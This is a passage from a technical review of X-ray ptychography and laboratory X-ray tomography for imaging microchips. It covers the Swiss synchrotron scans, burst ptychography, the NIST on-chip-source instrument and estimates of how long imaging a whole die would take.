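Holler and colleagues scanned a small part of the chip in their 2019 paper, although their abstract claims images of "an entire chip volume". In the supplement, they marked the scanned areas on a photograph of the chip, which measures 2.5 by 2.5 mm. The larger area is a box of 300 by 300 µm, or about 1.4% of the chip. The circle scanned at 18.9 nm covers about 0.02% of the chip.

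The claim is fair in the sense that the whole chip sat in the instrument, which has a range of 10 by 10 mm, so the operators could have moved any part of it into the beam. But they did not image all of it, even coarsely, and the resolution in the larger box was only 500 nm. In a chip with Intel's 10 nm interconnect, a scan at that resolution would separate the wires in only the top two of the thirteen metal layers.

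### The wobble in the beam

The resolution improved little after 2017. Holler recalls in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) that better equipment and software improved it by a nanometre or two, then no further. In 2021 the group started a project to find out why progress had stopped.

Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues found that shortening the exposures made the diffraction patterns sharper. If the sample and beam had been perfectly still, shorter exposures would only have made the patterns noisier, so the group concluded that the beam was moving. In *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography*, they later measured instabilities of 20 nm, which was larger than the resolution they had been unable to improve on.

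A short exposure avoids blur from movement but collects too few photons to reconstruct a chip. Burst ptychography therefore takes many exposures at each spot, each a few milliseconds long, which together collect as many photons as one long exposure. The program compares the frames, works out where the beam was in each one, and adds up only those in which it was in the same place, because adding all of them would reproduce the blur. This gives several sharp patterns per spot, each with enough light, and a better record of where the beam was.

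Mixed-state ptychography, an earlier method, also deals with an unsteady beam. It keeps the long exposure and treats the blurred pattern as a sum of patterns from several different beams. The software has to work out those beams from the blurred pattern alone. Burst ptychography measures the movement over time, so the software has less to infer. Aidukas and colleagues tried both methods on a chip, and the burst images were significantly better. However, burst ptychography needs a faster detector and produces what Aidukas calls "a huge mountain of data".

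A rough calculation supports the group's explanation that the beam's movement blurred the 2017 image. Under the fourth-power law, going from 14.6 to 4 nm should take nearly 180 times as many photons for the same area. Yet the 2024 scan took about 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), compared with about a day in 2017. A smaller sample and better optics can explain part of this discrepancy, but probably not all of it, so the 2017 scan must have collected enough photons for a sharper image than it produced.

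Holler told Physics Today that the same approach could improve the resolution at any existing ptychography beamline with enough computing power. It corrects for an unsteady microscope as well as an unsteady beam, so simpler instruments may benefit even more.

### Back-propagation

Once the blur was gone, the sample's thickness became the problem, because the depth of field at 4 nm resolution is at most a few hundred nanometres.

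The geometry of the measurement explains why. Ordinary tomography assumes that each projection measures a flat slice of Fourier space, but the real surface is a shallow bowl. It is part of a sphere with a radius of 1/λ, where λ is the wavelength. The bowl and the flat slice touch in the middle, where the coarse ripples are, and separate toward the edge, where the fine ones are. For a half-period resolution r, the finest ripples have a spacing of 2r, and there the gap between bowl and slice is

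h ≈ λ / (8r²)

If the software ignores this gap, it puts each fine ripple in the volume with a slight tilt. The resulting error is zero at mid-depth and grows toward the top and bottom of the sample, where it reaches h · T/2 cycles for a sample of thickness T. Suppose that a quarter of a cycle is the largest acceptable error. The greatest thickness is then

T = 1/(2h) = 4r² / λ

For a resolution of 4 nm and a wavelength of 0.2 nm, the formula gives 320 nm. For a resolution of 14.6 nm, it gives a little over 4 µm, about 13 times as much.

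Filtered back-propagation puts each measurement on the bowl instead of the flat slice. It calculates what the wave looked like at each depth in the sample and adds that picture to the volume there, instead of adding the same picture at every depth. Researchers had used the method for decades in visible-light tomography, where they could never ignore the effect because visible light spreads out much more than X-rays over the same distance. The method still assumes that the sample deflects each wave only once, which becomes less accurate as the sample gets thicker.

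Burst ptychography and a roughly tenfold gain in depth let Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) study the design and manufacture of a 7 nm chip down to its individual transistors (*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*).

The 2024 paper also reports an imaging rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second and describes it as 170 times faster, apparently than an earlier 7 nm scan of a small volume. The rate was about three times that of the fine scan of 2019, which ran at roughly 5,000 elements per second. But each element in 2024 had about a hundredth of the volume, so the instrument needed nearly 40 times as long to scan each cubic micrometre of chip.

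At 14,000 elements per second, 40 hours yields about two billion elements. Each is 4 nm on a side, so together they fill about 130 µm³, roughly a cube 5 µm on a side. The institute says that advanced chips pack more than 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a cube of that size would hold a few thousand transistors, out of the billions on a large processor.

### Scans since 2024

The 4 nm figure still seems to be the record for a chip. Aidukas and colleagues presented it again at a conference in 2025, and Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, cites it as the group's achievement. In the 2025 talk, the group also announced scanning methods that use the regular, layered structure of chips to save time and reduce the X-ray dose, but published no figures for them.

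*Soft X-ray Ptychography with SOPHIE* (Butcher, Finizio and colleagues, 2025) reports a resolution below 5 nm with a different instrument at the Swiss Light Source. The instrument uses 706 eV soft X-rays, which penetrate only about a micrometre of silicon, so it is useful for thin samples but not for a chip with several micrometres of metal on top of its transistors.

The Swiss Light Source was being upgraded when the 4 nm result came out. Physics Today wrote that the brighter beam could, in theory, shorten the 40-hour measurement to one hour. Nobody has been able to test this yet. According to an undated status page of the Paul Scherrer Institute, installation of the mirrors has been postponed, the beamline is still being commissioned, and the coherent flux is still to be determined.

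The upgrade of the Advanced Photon Source in the United States is finished, according to Photonics Online's *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026). A new instrument there, the PtychoProbe, is meant to approach a resolution of one nanometre. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* describes two-dimensional maps of up to 10 by 10 mm and three-dimensional imaging of samples up to 3 mm across, with user access from mid-2026. These are design goals, and the instrument does not yet appear to have produced a published chip scan.

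*Non-Destructive Three-Dimensional Visualization of High-Aspect-Ratio Etched Holes Achieved* (2026), an announcement from NanoTerasu, a new synchrotron in Japan, describes ptychographic tomography of deep, narrow holes. Manufacturers etch these holes to make 3D NAND flash memory, in which memory cells are stacked on top of one another. The technique could help a factory adjust its etching. The sample was not a finished circuit, and the announcement gives no resolution.

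The most detailed recent result on a finished chip comes from PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg that has not had an upgrade of this kind. In *BeST*, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026) scanned an ordinary STM32 microcontroller, made at the 40 nm node, after thinning it from the back. They used 12.4 keV X-rays, which have twice the energy of those in the Swiss scans and pass through silicon much more easily. They turned the chip through 120 degrees and recorded 240 views, each with 2,116 diffraction patterns.

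The team first reconstructed each view separately and then combined them, as most groups do. The wiring appeared streaked and broken, and they judged the result unsuitable for further analysis. The estimated beam positions were probably inconsistent between views. These positions differed by about 12.5 nm on average from those the team found later.

The new method fits a single volume directly to all the diffraction patterns instead of reconstructing each view separately first. It corrects the beam positions during the fit, so that all the views are consistent with the same chip. A volume of this size has about 16 billion voxels, too many to adjust one by one in practice. The program therefore represents the chip with at most 160 million soft-edged ellipsoids, whose projections it can calculate with a formula. This cut the memory for the volume from 120 to 7.7 GiB, and the calculation took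 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The repeating wires of the lowest metal layer and the contacts beneath them became clear.

The 23 nm that Gruen and colleagues report is the width of the blur at a few selected edges, so it isn't directly comparable with the Swiss figures. They warn that it does not establish the resolution throughout the volume. The program is also biased towards volumes with sharp borders, which could make the edges look sharper than the data alone would. Still, the reconstructed area is somewhat larger than the 2019 circle, and the experiment made use of a scan that the usual software could not use.

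### What the scans would show at current nodes

The chips in these experiments are older than those in today's AI data centres. Foundries publish few exact dimensions, so most of the figures below are approximate:

| Node | Tightest metal pitch | Width of one wire | Silicon that carries the current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | 80 nm | 40 nm | Fins 8 nm wide |
| 7 nm | 36 to 40 nm | 18 to 20 nm | Fins 6 to 7 nm wide |
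| 3 nm | 23 to 24 nm | 12 nm | Mostly fins, 5 to 6 nm wide |
| 2 nm | 20 to 22 nm | 10 to 11 nm | Nanosheets 5 nm thick |

The row for 7 nm includes Intel's 10 nm process, which is about as dense as other companies' 7 nm processes. A nanosheet is a thin, flat strip of silicon, usually a few tens of nanometres wide. Transistors at the 2 nm node have several stacked nanosheets, with the gate wrapped around each. Vias in the lowest layers are roughly as wide as the wires they connect.

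At a resolution of 4 nm, a wire at the 7 nm node is between four and five resolution elements wide. That is enough to follow every metal layer and via, and to notice if a wire is much too thin. At the 2 nm node, a wire is less than three elements wide. An analyst should still be able to tell it from its neighbour and trace it, but would not see a dent of 2 or 3 nm in its side.

The transistors are harder to image. A fin or nanosheet is barely wider than one resolution element, so its exact shape can't be resolved. Contrast is also a problem. Copper has about three and a half times the electron density of silicon, but silicon and silicon dioxide differ by only about 5%, so a fin surrounded by oxide is almost invisible. The place where the gate crosses the fin is easier to see, because the gate's metal surrounds the silicon and outlines it. This is consistent with the results of Aidukas and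 colleagues, who identified individual transistors at the 7 nm node.

All of this applies to a small piece of a chip. A whole chip scanned at a resolution of 18.9 nm, as in 2019, would show wires with a pitch of 38 nm or more. In the Intel 10 nm stack, the layers from M6 upward have pitches of at least 84 nm and would be clear. M0, at 40 nm, and M2 to M5, at 44 to 52 nm, would be close to the limit, and the wires of M1, at 36 nm, would merge. The finest layers of a 2 nm chip have a pitch little more than half of what such a scan can resolve. Those layers contain most of the short connections inside and between standard cells, so an analyst could follow the long-distance wiring but not work out which logical operation each cell performs.

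Burst ptychography should also help with whole chips, since laminography uses the same beam. But if the number of photons becomes the limit, improving the resolution from 18.9 to 4 nm would require about 500 times as many photons for the same area. The 2019 scan of a circle only 40 µm across already took more than two days.

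## Can it be done without a synchrotron?

So far, chips have been imaged without a synchrotron only if they are old. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have made three-dimensional images of copper wires 160 nm wide, on a chip from the 130 nm node, with an instrument that fits in an ordinary laboratory. The finest wires on a current processor are more than ten times narrower.

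There are still good reasons to want a laboratory instrument. Synchrotrons are scarce, and Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) point out in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* that a laboratory instrument is easier to reconcile with the security requirements of governments and companies. Chip factories investigating a failed chip also want an answer within about a day.

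### Too few photons

A laboratory X-ray source fires electrons at a piece of metal. The electrons knock other electrons out of the metal's atoms or swerve past the nuclei, and both processes give off X-rays in every direction. A synchrotron emits X-rays in a narrow beam, so far more of them reach a small sample.

A sharper picture makes the shortage worse because it requires more photons, by the fourth-power law described earlier, and a smaller source, since a wider source blurs the image. Levine and colleagues note that a source's output falls at least as fast as the square of its width. Making a picture twice as sharp therefore requires 16 times as many photons from a source that emits at most a quarter as many, so the measurement takes at least 64 times as long.

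Coherent photons are much rarer still. Different points on the metal emit X-rays independently, so the X-rays are coherent only within a narrow cone, whose angle is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the source. For a spot 100 nm wide and a wavelength of 0.13 nm, the angle is less than a tenth of a degree, and only about one photon in seven million leaves within the cone.

In its latest experiment, the NIST instrument counted about a million photons per second on a detector that covered about a thirty-sixth of all directions. Its source must have emitted roughly 40 million per second, of which five or six were coherent and so usable for ptychography. The Swiss scan of 2019 recorded a diffraction pattern about every seventh of a second. At that pace, by this rough calculation, the NIST source would supply less than one usable photon per pattern. This is why *Design of a 3000-pixel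 transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) describes ptychography as typically needing a synchrotron.

The NIST instrument instead measures X-ray absorption, which gives a weaker signal than phase. According to Levine and colleagues, 80 nm of copper transmits 98.2% of the X-rays, and 80 nm of the surrounding glass transmits 99.3%. That difference is only about 1%, and because photon counts vary at random, it takes about 10,000 photons to reduce the variation to the same size.

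### An X-ray source on the chip itself

Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) describe the instrument in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope*. It takes up 1.65 by 1.30 m of floor and is 2 m tall. Its main idea is to make the X-rays a few micrometres from the wires, in a metal film on the chip. In its present form, it works like this:

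1. Technicians remove the chip's upper metal layers until six are left, three of wires and three of vias, with a total thickness of 3.3 µm. They thin the silicon on the other side to 8.6 µm and coat it with 100 nm of platinum.
2. An electron microscope focuses its beam on the platinum. The platinum gives off X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide.
3. The X-rays spread out in a cone through the silicon and the circuit, where the copper wires cast faint shadows.
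4. A detector 256 mm from the spot records the shadows.
5. A stage moves the chip by about 1.5 µm and the detector records again, until the scan covers an area of about 25 by 10 µm. The stage then tilts the chip by 7.5 degrees and the scan starts over.
6. A program searches for the volume that best explains all the shadows.

The image grows on its way to the detector, as the shadow of a hand grows when the hand moves toward the lamp. The magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to circuit. The middle of the circuit is 10.26 µm from the platinum, so the magnification is

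256 mm / 10.26 µm ≈ 25,000

Each detector pixel is 75 µm wide but covers only 3 nm of the chip, so the size of the X-ray spot, not the pixel size, limits the sharpness. With a separate source 1 mm from the circuit, the detector would have to be 25 m away to get the same magnification, and it would catch hardly any photons.

The team chose the film by simulating four metals at three beam energies. A thicker film stops more electrons and so produces more X-rays, but the electrons also scatter sideways in it and widen the spot. A beam 80 nm wide spreads by about a quarter in 100 nm of platinum. Platinum also has a strong emission line at 9.4 keV, just above the energy at which copper's absorption jumps, so the copper wires show about as much contrast as absorption can produce.

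The chip stays in one flat piece, but Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer works after preparation. They call the method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated.

### The 2023 reconstruction

Some electrons pass through the platinum and produce X-rays deeper in the sample, over a wider area, which blurs the shadows. The first version of the instrument therefore had a detector that measured the energy of every photon, so the team could pick out the photons that came from the platinum.

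Each pixel of this detector is a transition-edge sensor, a metal film cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, where it is on the verge of losing its superconductivity. A single X-ray photon warms the film enough to change its resistance measurably, and the size of the change gives the photon's energy. The sensors could separate energies about 18 eV apart at 8 keV. The detector had only 240 sensors, each about a third of a millimetre wide, and about 200 gave usable data.

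Levine and colleagues used this detector to scan a region from 12 angles. They could scan only one angle a day, partly because the stage took time to settle after each rotation and partly because the cooling system could not run continuously. Collecting the data, including repeats, took 20 days.

The program reconstructed a volume of 7.5 million voxels from 2.6 million measurements. Because there were more unknowns than measurements, it needed an extra assumption and, much like the Swiss group's software, favoured uniform blocks with sharp borders. The wires in all three layers matched the design file, which the program had not used. Levine and colleagues knew of no similar structure-by-structure comparison, although the Swiss group had compared its detector chip with the design in 2017.

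The most prominent objects in the images were metal squares about 0.7 µm wide that were not in the design file. Foundries add these squares to empty areas so that each layer polishes evenly. Anyone who compares a scan with a layout file has to expect such harmless additions.

The lowest vias hardly showed up at first. They became prominent when the team added photons of 5.4 to 6.4 keV, which suggests they are tungsten or tantalum rather than copper. But some neighbouring vias merged in the image, because the program's prior assumption penalises rapid changes between metal and glass, and a row of vias consists of such changes.

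The team hardly needed the detector's fine energy resolution. Photons with energies near the platinum line gave essentially the same picture as those from the line itself, because 87% of the photons in that range came from the platinum, according to Nakamura and colleagues' simulations. A simpler detector with a much larger area would therefore be enough for wires of this size. The team estimated that a commercial one could make the instrument about 850 times faster.

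### How the instrument became 800 times faster

Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. Their commercial detector has more than four million pixels on an area of 155 by 162 mm. It counts individual photons but does not measure each one's energy precisely. The team scanned the same region of the same sample as before, about 1,200 µm³, in just over 10 hours. The earlier scan took about 240 hours according to one part of the paper and 210 according to another.

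The new scan collected 40 billion photons, compared with 1 billion used in the earlier reconstruction, and took about a twentieth of the time. The team multiplies the two:

40 × 20 = 800

This is a gain in photons per hour. The scan became about 20 times shorter. The gain for a picture of similar quality lies between these two figures. The team saw no meaningful loss of resolution when they reconstructed the circuit from less than two hours of the new data, so a comparable picture now takes less than a hundredth of the time.

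The two photon counts are also not quite comparable. The earlier count of a billion included only photons between 9.1 and 10.1 keV, where copper stands out best. Most of the new photons have energies between 4 and 10 keV, and the lower-energy ones give less contrast for copper and more often come from outside the platinum. So the information gained per hour has probably grown by a factor of less than 800.

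Most of the improvement comes from the detector's size. It catches X-rays from a range of directions roughly 80 times as large as the old one did. It also records the circuit from many angles at once, because the rays that reach its opposite edges leave the source 33.5 degrees apart. Seven positions of the chip covered 78.5 degrees. The team expects the depth resolution to be 1.6 times worse than the sideways resolution with this range, and 3.5 times worse with only one position.

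The computing takes about an hour on a workstation if the program treats the X-ray source as a point. The published images took about 24 hours on a cluster because the program accounted for the source's real shape.

Fonseca and colleagues report a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, based partly on Fourier shell correlation, which gave 77 nm. They use the full spacing of the finest ripple, while the Swiss group uses half the spacing, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. A ripple also needs at least two voxels per cycle. The voxels are 40 nm wide and 80 nm tall, so the finest ripple they can hold has a spacing of 80 nm sideways and 160 nm in depth, and 77 nm cannot describe the resolution in depth. Edge sharpness within a layer gave a similar figure of 82 nm. The firmest result is that the 160 nm wires are clearly visible, since the team could check them against the design. The team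 expects the instrument could already image features of about 75 nm, but has not yet shown this on a chip that has them.

They also expect a better electron microscope column to double the resolution. Going much further will be difficult. A smaller spot requires a thinner film, which stops fewer electrons, so a larger share of the X-rays will come from elsewhere in the sample. Nakamura and colleagues suggest replacing the film with tiny metal structures whose size would set the size of the source. This would again require the energy-resolving detector, to pick out the X-rays from these structures. Diffraction also becomes a problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that the program can treat the images as simple shadows only for features larger than about 35 nm, and has to model the X-rays as waves for smaller ones.

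Time is the largest obstacle. Suppose that the present instrument needs two hours for its 1,200 µm³ at a resolution of 80 nm. At 20 nm, about the width of the finest wires at the 7 nm node, the scaling described above gives

2 hours × 64 × 64 = 8,192 hours

or more than 11 months for the same small volume. Modern electron columns can deliver about 100 times the current that Nakamura and colleagues used, which could reduce this to days if the spot stays small enough.

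### RAVEN

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, funded much of the early work through its Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN) program. The 2022 design paper for the 3,000-pixel detector names the program, as does *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022), a companion to Levine and colleagues' paper.

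The researchers on these papers came mainly from NIST, the University of Colorado and Sandia National Laboratories. They thank BAE Systems, a defence company, for helping to develop the original concept and set up the first instrument, but do not say whether RAVEN paid for that work.

The papers on the instrument do not state RAVEN's targets, its budget, which other teams it funded or how it ended. The program's name implies that speed mattered. Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues describe imaging areas of around a square millimetre at a resolution of 10 to 100 nm as a general challenge, not as a RAVEN requirement.

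The papers document the 160 nm reconstruction and the start of a larger energy-resolving detector. The researchers planned 3,000 sensors, which they expected to be up to 60 times faster than the first 240. By late 2022 they had built a section with room for 992 sensors and had 818 working. *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024), a review, describes the expansion to 3,000 as still under way. The 2026 scan, funded by a US Department of Commerce program for measurement in chip manufacturing, used the commercial detector instead.

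### Commercial and academic microscopes

Fonseca and colleagues compare their instrument with other laboratory X-ray microscopes:

| Instrument | Resolution | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial microscopes | 300 nm to 1 µm | Manufacturers' product pages |
| Academic instruments that work without a vacuum | 300 to 600 nm | Published work on chip inspection |
| Another academic instrument | 177 nm | Published scans of catalysts, not chips |
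| Other instruments based on electron microscopes | 100 to 150 nm | Published scans of chips, with more destructive preparation |
| NIST instrument | 75 to 80 nm | Published scan of a chip thinned to six layers |

They conclude that the industry has no good way to image chips quickly, in-house and without damage at resolutions below 500 nm. The 2018 review they cite for this may miss newer products.

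The range for commercial microscopes also excludes those with the highest resolution. Levine and colleagues mention commercial systems with X-ray lenses that show promise of reaching resolutions of several tens of nanometres, but only over small volumes. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the volumes are small because laboratory instruments reach their best resolution with low-energy X-rays, which a thick sample absorbs. The user therefore has to pick a region a few micrometres across and destroy the chip around it, as the Swiss group did when it cut its pillars in 2017.

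### Lasers and compact accelerators

A laser can also produce X-rays through high-harmonic generation, in which a very short laser pulse makes the atoms of a noble gas emit soft X-rays. This light is coherent, and Rosenzweig, Majernik and colleagues (2020) note in *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* that researchers have begun to use such tabletop sources for ptychography.

Invisix, a company in Eindhoven, wants to use the technique in chip factories. Techzine reports that it has raised €20 million and licensed more than a decade of research from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The main evidence so far is a 2023 demonstration with Intel and imec, which measured transistors of the type used at the 2 nm node. Invisix has not yet built its first production system. It claims to inspect chips in unprecedented detail, but Techzine's article gives no resolution or speed.

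Even if the claim holds, the system would suit a different task. Techzine cites a comparison in which the system measures more than four times as many parameters at once as optical scatterometry. Scatterometry infers the dimensions of a repeated pattern from the way it scatters light, which helps a factory check a known design but does not trace unknown wiring. Because soft X-rays penetrate so little, they are also more useful on wafers still in production than on finished chips.

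A compact X-ray free-electron laser could in principle supply coherent X-rays that penetrate a chip. The laser accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them through a row of alternating magnets. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side and emit X-rays in step with one another. Existing machines are about half a kilometre to several kilometres long, and two of the smaller ones cost about $400 million each. Rosenzweig and colleagues propose a version about 40 m long, with stronger accelerating fields and more closely spaced magnets. They list chip inspection by ptychography as one of its uses.

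The study estimates the cost at about $32 million. This figure excludes development costs and applies to later copies of a model that produces soft X-rays. The study also covers a model that produces the hard X-rays needed to image a chip, but does not give its cost.

The laser would fire up to 120 pulses per second. At that rate, with one diffraction pattern per pulse, the 1.4 million patterns of the 2019 Swiss scan would take a little over three hours. The pulses would have to be weak enough to spare the chip. Biologists use existing X-ray lasers at full power, which destroys the sample just after the pattern is recorded. Rosenzweig and colleagues argue that ptychography needs much less power, so the lower output of a compact machine would be acceptable. When they published the design in 2020, the electron source it depends on was still under development at the University of California,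 Los Angeles.

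## How long would it take to image a whole die?

At the pace of the scans published so far, imaging a whole die finely enough to trace its smallest wires would take decades at best, and more likely centuries. Nobody has tried it, so every figure for a whole die is an extrapolation from a much smaller region. The calculation needs the volume, the resolution and the imaging rate in resolution elements per second:

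time = volume / (resolution³ × rate)

One square centimetre of chip, 5 µm deep, has a volume of 500 million µm³. An element 20 nm on a side takes up 0.000008 µm³, so the volume contains about 63 trillion elements. At 14,000 elements per second, the rate of the 2024 Swiss scan, imaging them all would take 4.5 billion seconds, or about 140 years. At a resolution of 4 nm there are 125 times as many elements, so imaging them at the same rate would take 17,700 years.

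The 2019 scan times can be scaled up by area to estimate the time for a whole die. *Chip Scan* reports that the fine scan took 60 hours, somewhat more than the 53 hours its settings imply. It covered a circle of 1,257 µm², and a square centimetre is almost 80,000 times that area. The NIST laboratory instrument needed about 10 hours for a region of just over 360 µm².

| Basis | Resolution | Time for 1 cm² |
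|---|---|---|
| 2019 fine scan | 18.9 nm | 545 years |
| 2019 overview scan, 300 × 300 µm in 30 hours | 500 nm | 3.8 years |
| 2024 rate, 5 µm deep | 20 nm | 140 years |
| 2024 rate, 5 µm deep | 4 nm | 17,700 years |
| NIST instrument, six layers only | 75 to 80 nm | 316 years |

These figures assume uninterrupted measurement. *SLS-2* (Streun, Garvey and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Swiss Light Source supplied users with about 5,000 hours of beam per year before its upgrade. At that rate, 545 years of uninterrupted measurement would have taken more than 950 calendar years.

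The size of the die matters just as much. The chip in the 2019 experiment was only 2.5 mm on a side, and imaging all of it would have taken 34 years. At the same rate, a die of one square millimetre would take about five and a half years, so designers of verification chips have a good reason to keep them small.

### Smaller elements need more light

For a given instrument, the imaging rate in the formula falls as the elements get smaller, because each one needs more photons.

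If the side of an element shrinks by half, a copper cube of the new size shifts the phase of the wave half as much. Photon counts vary at random, so detecting half the signal takes four times as many photons through the face of the cube. That face has a quarter of the area, so each square micrometre of chip needs 16 times as many photons, as the fourth-power law predicts. The chip now contains eight times as many elements, and each photon passes through every element in its path, so the total number of photons divided by the number of elements only doubles. If the supply of photons limits the speed, the instrument images half as many elements per second.

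Under this law, if the 2024 instrument was limited by the number of photons at 4 nm, it could in principle image 20 nm elements five times as fast, which would cut the 140 years to 28. But scaling the 2019 scan down to 4 nm by the same law gives about 270,000 years instead of 17,700. One reason for the gap is that the 2024 sample was a tiny piece of a chip. An intact die lies at a slant in the beam, and in 2019 only about a quarter of the photons got through. The estimate of 17,700 years for a whole die at 4 nm is therefore probably too low.

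The overview scan was much slower than the law predicts. At a resolution of 500 nm, it should have needed roughly 490,000 times fewer photons per square micrometre than a scan at 18.9 nm, yet it covered its area only about 140 times as fast. Something else must have slowed it down, such as the time the stage needed to move between spots, so coarse scans could become much faster without a brighter beam.

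### A beam ten thousand times brighter

Holler and colleagues expected the coherent flux to grow by a factor of 10,000. A better source would contribute a factor of 100, a wider band of wavelengths a factor of 10, and more efficient optics another 10. If a scan could use all of that flux, the imaging time would fall from 545 years to 20 days.

The source has improved the most. A synchrotron's emittance is the size of its electron beam multiplied by the spread of the beam's directions, and a smaller emittance makes a larger share of the X-rays coherent. Streun and colleagues give the rule of thumb that emittance falls with the third power of the number of bending magnets around the ring. The old Swiss ring had 12 arcs with three bends each, and the new one has 12 arcs with seven, which alone reduces emittance by a factor of (7/3)³, or about 13. A new arrangement of magnets, some of which bend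 the electrons slightly the wrong way, can contribute up to another factor of five. The plan was to reduce the emittance 40-fold from 5 nm. The new ring runs at about 0.15 nm, a reduction of a little more than 30-fold.

Paul Scherrer Institute's *SLS 2.0* also forecasts up to 1,000 times more brilliance at some beamlines, thanks to new undulators, the rows of magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays. Brilliance measures how many photons come from a small source in a narrow range of directions and wavelengths, and coherent flux rises in proportion to it. But the figure is a maximum, and it may not apply to the beamline where the group images chips. If the 40-hour scan takes one hour after the upgrade, as Physics Today says, the gain there would be 40-fold, but nobody has measured it yet.

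No published chip scan has yet shown the gain from a wider band of wavelengths. Most ptychography beamlines use a silicon crystal to select a band about one seven-thousandth as wide as the wavelength. A mirror coated with many thin layers reflects a wider band and so wastes fewer photons, but each wavelength produces a diffraction pattern of a slightly different size, which smears the outer part of the combined pattern. A band ten times as wide should still be tolerable if the beam spot is no wider than about 1,400 times the resolution, or 27 µm at 19 nm resolution and less than 6 µm at 4 nm. Holler says the Swiss beamline has "an entirely new optics concept" for coherent imaging and a fast shutter to cope with the expected X-ray power. He does not say in his summary whether the concept includes a wider band.

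The last factor of 10 depends on replacing the lens that shapes the beam. The usual lens is a Fresnel zone plate, a disc of fine concentric rings that sends only a small part of the X-rays to the focus. Curved mirrors lose far fewer. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) shows that mirrors can also produce sharp images. The researchers reached a resolution below 8 nm with mirrors at HEPS, a new synchrotron in China, which they believe is a first for this type of mirror. Their sample was a flat test chart, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a three-dimensional chip scan with mirrors would be. In Switzerland, the installation of mirrors has been postponed.

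By October 2026, then, one part of the gain exists in the ring, another has worked on a test chart elsewhere, and there is no published evidence of the third on a chip. Here is what each level of gain would mean at 18.9 nm if the instrument could use all of it:

| Gain in coherent flux | 1 cm² | 1 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| None (2019) | 545 years | 5.5 years |
| 40 (source) | 14 years | 50 days |
| 400 (source and mirrors) | 16 months | 5 days |
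| 10,000 (the full projection) | 20 days | 5 hours |

Holler and colleagues' own prediction is more cautious than the estimate in the bottom row. With the full gain, they predict that one square millimetre would take less than 30 hours at a resolution of 50 nm. At that rate, a square centimetre would take up to four months. By the fourth-power law, the photons for a square centimetre would arrive in about 10 hours, so the prediction presumably allows for other limits.

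### Stages and detectors

The fine scan of 2019 recorded about 1,100 diffraction patterns for every square micrometre. A square centimetre at the same density would require 110 billion patterns. To collect them in 20 days, the instrument would have to record 64,000 patterns per second, compared with about six per second in 2019.

In a step scan, the stage moves, then stops while the detector records. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports that the best systems need about 5 ms for each move. At that rate, the moves alone would take nearly 18 years for a square centimetre, however bright the beam. The upgrade in Switzerland does not directly address this, since the ptychography instruments there have remained largely unchanged, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute.

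Continuous scanning removes most of the pauses. The stage moves the sample at a constant speed while the detector records. This blurs each pattern, but mixed-state ptychography can correct for much of the blur. Batey and colleagues built such a system at Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron. Their motion controller could calculate only 1,000 positions per second, so they recorded extra patterns between those positions and estimated the sample's position for each one from its steady movement. They could then record 9,000 patterns per second, their detector's maximum.

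The team could run the detector at its top speed for only 30 seconds at a time. It could run continuously at no more than 3,000 patterns per second, and at that rate the 110 billion patterns would take 14 months. At the top speed, each pixel could count no higher than 15 photons. The test averaged less than one photon per pixel in the brightest part of the pattern, and the team estimated that the detector could handle about ten times more flux. A beam 10,000 times brighter needs a detector that can count faster and to higher numbers.

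Faster scans were also less sharp. On a test chart, Batey and colleagues measured a resolution of 58 nm at 200 patterns per second and 284 nm at 1,000. Shortening the exposures further at the same speed worsened the resolution to 404 nm, which suggests that the fast scans collected too few photons. Their fastest scan covered 273 µm² per second at 285 nm. Even at that speed and resolution, a single view of a square centimetre would take more than four days, and a three-dimensional image needs many views.

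Still, continuous scanning has already helped with real chips. Kang, Wu and colleagues used it to scan a piece of a 16 nm chip at the Advanced Photon Source before its upgrade (*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition*, 2023). They covered 25 by 93 µm from 349 angles in 12.5 hours. At that rate, a square centimetre would take 61 years. That is nine times as fast as the 2019 scan, though the two images may not be equally sharp.

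Keeping the sample turning can also save time. Normally the stage stops at every spot for each new angle. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* describes a scan that turns the sample continuously at each spot before moving it to the next, which reduced the time lost to movement by a factor of 11. The samples were mostly biological, and the method used a wide beam and a few positions per view. Imaging a large die at a resolution of 20 nm would require a much more precise turntable, one that stays on course to within a few nanometres as it moves.

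A wider beam spot would reduce the number of patterns, because each would cover more of the chip. But it would also produce finer detail in each pattern, so the detector would need more pixels, and the total amount of data would stay about the same.

### Several beams at once

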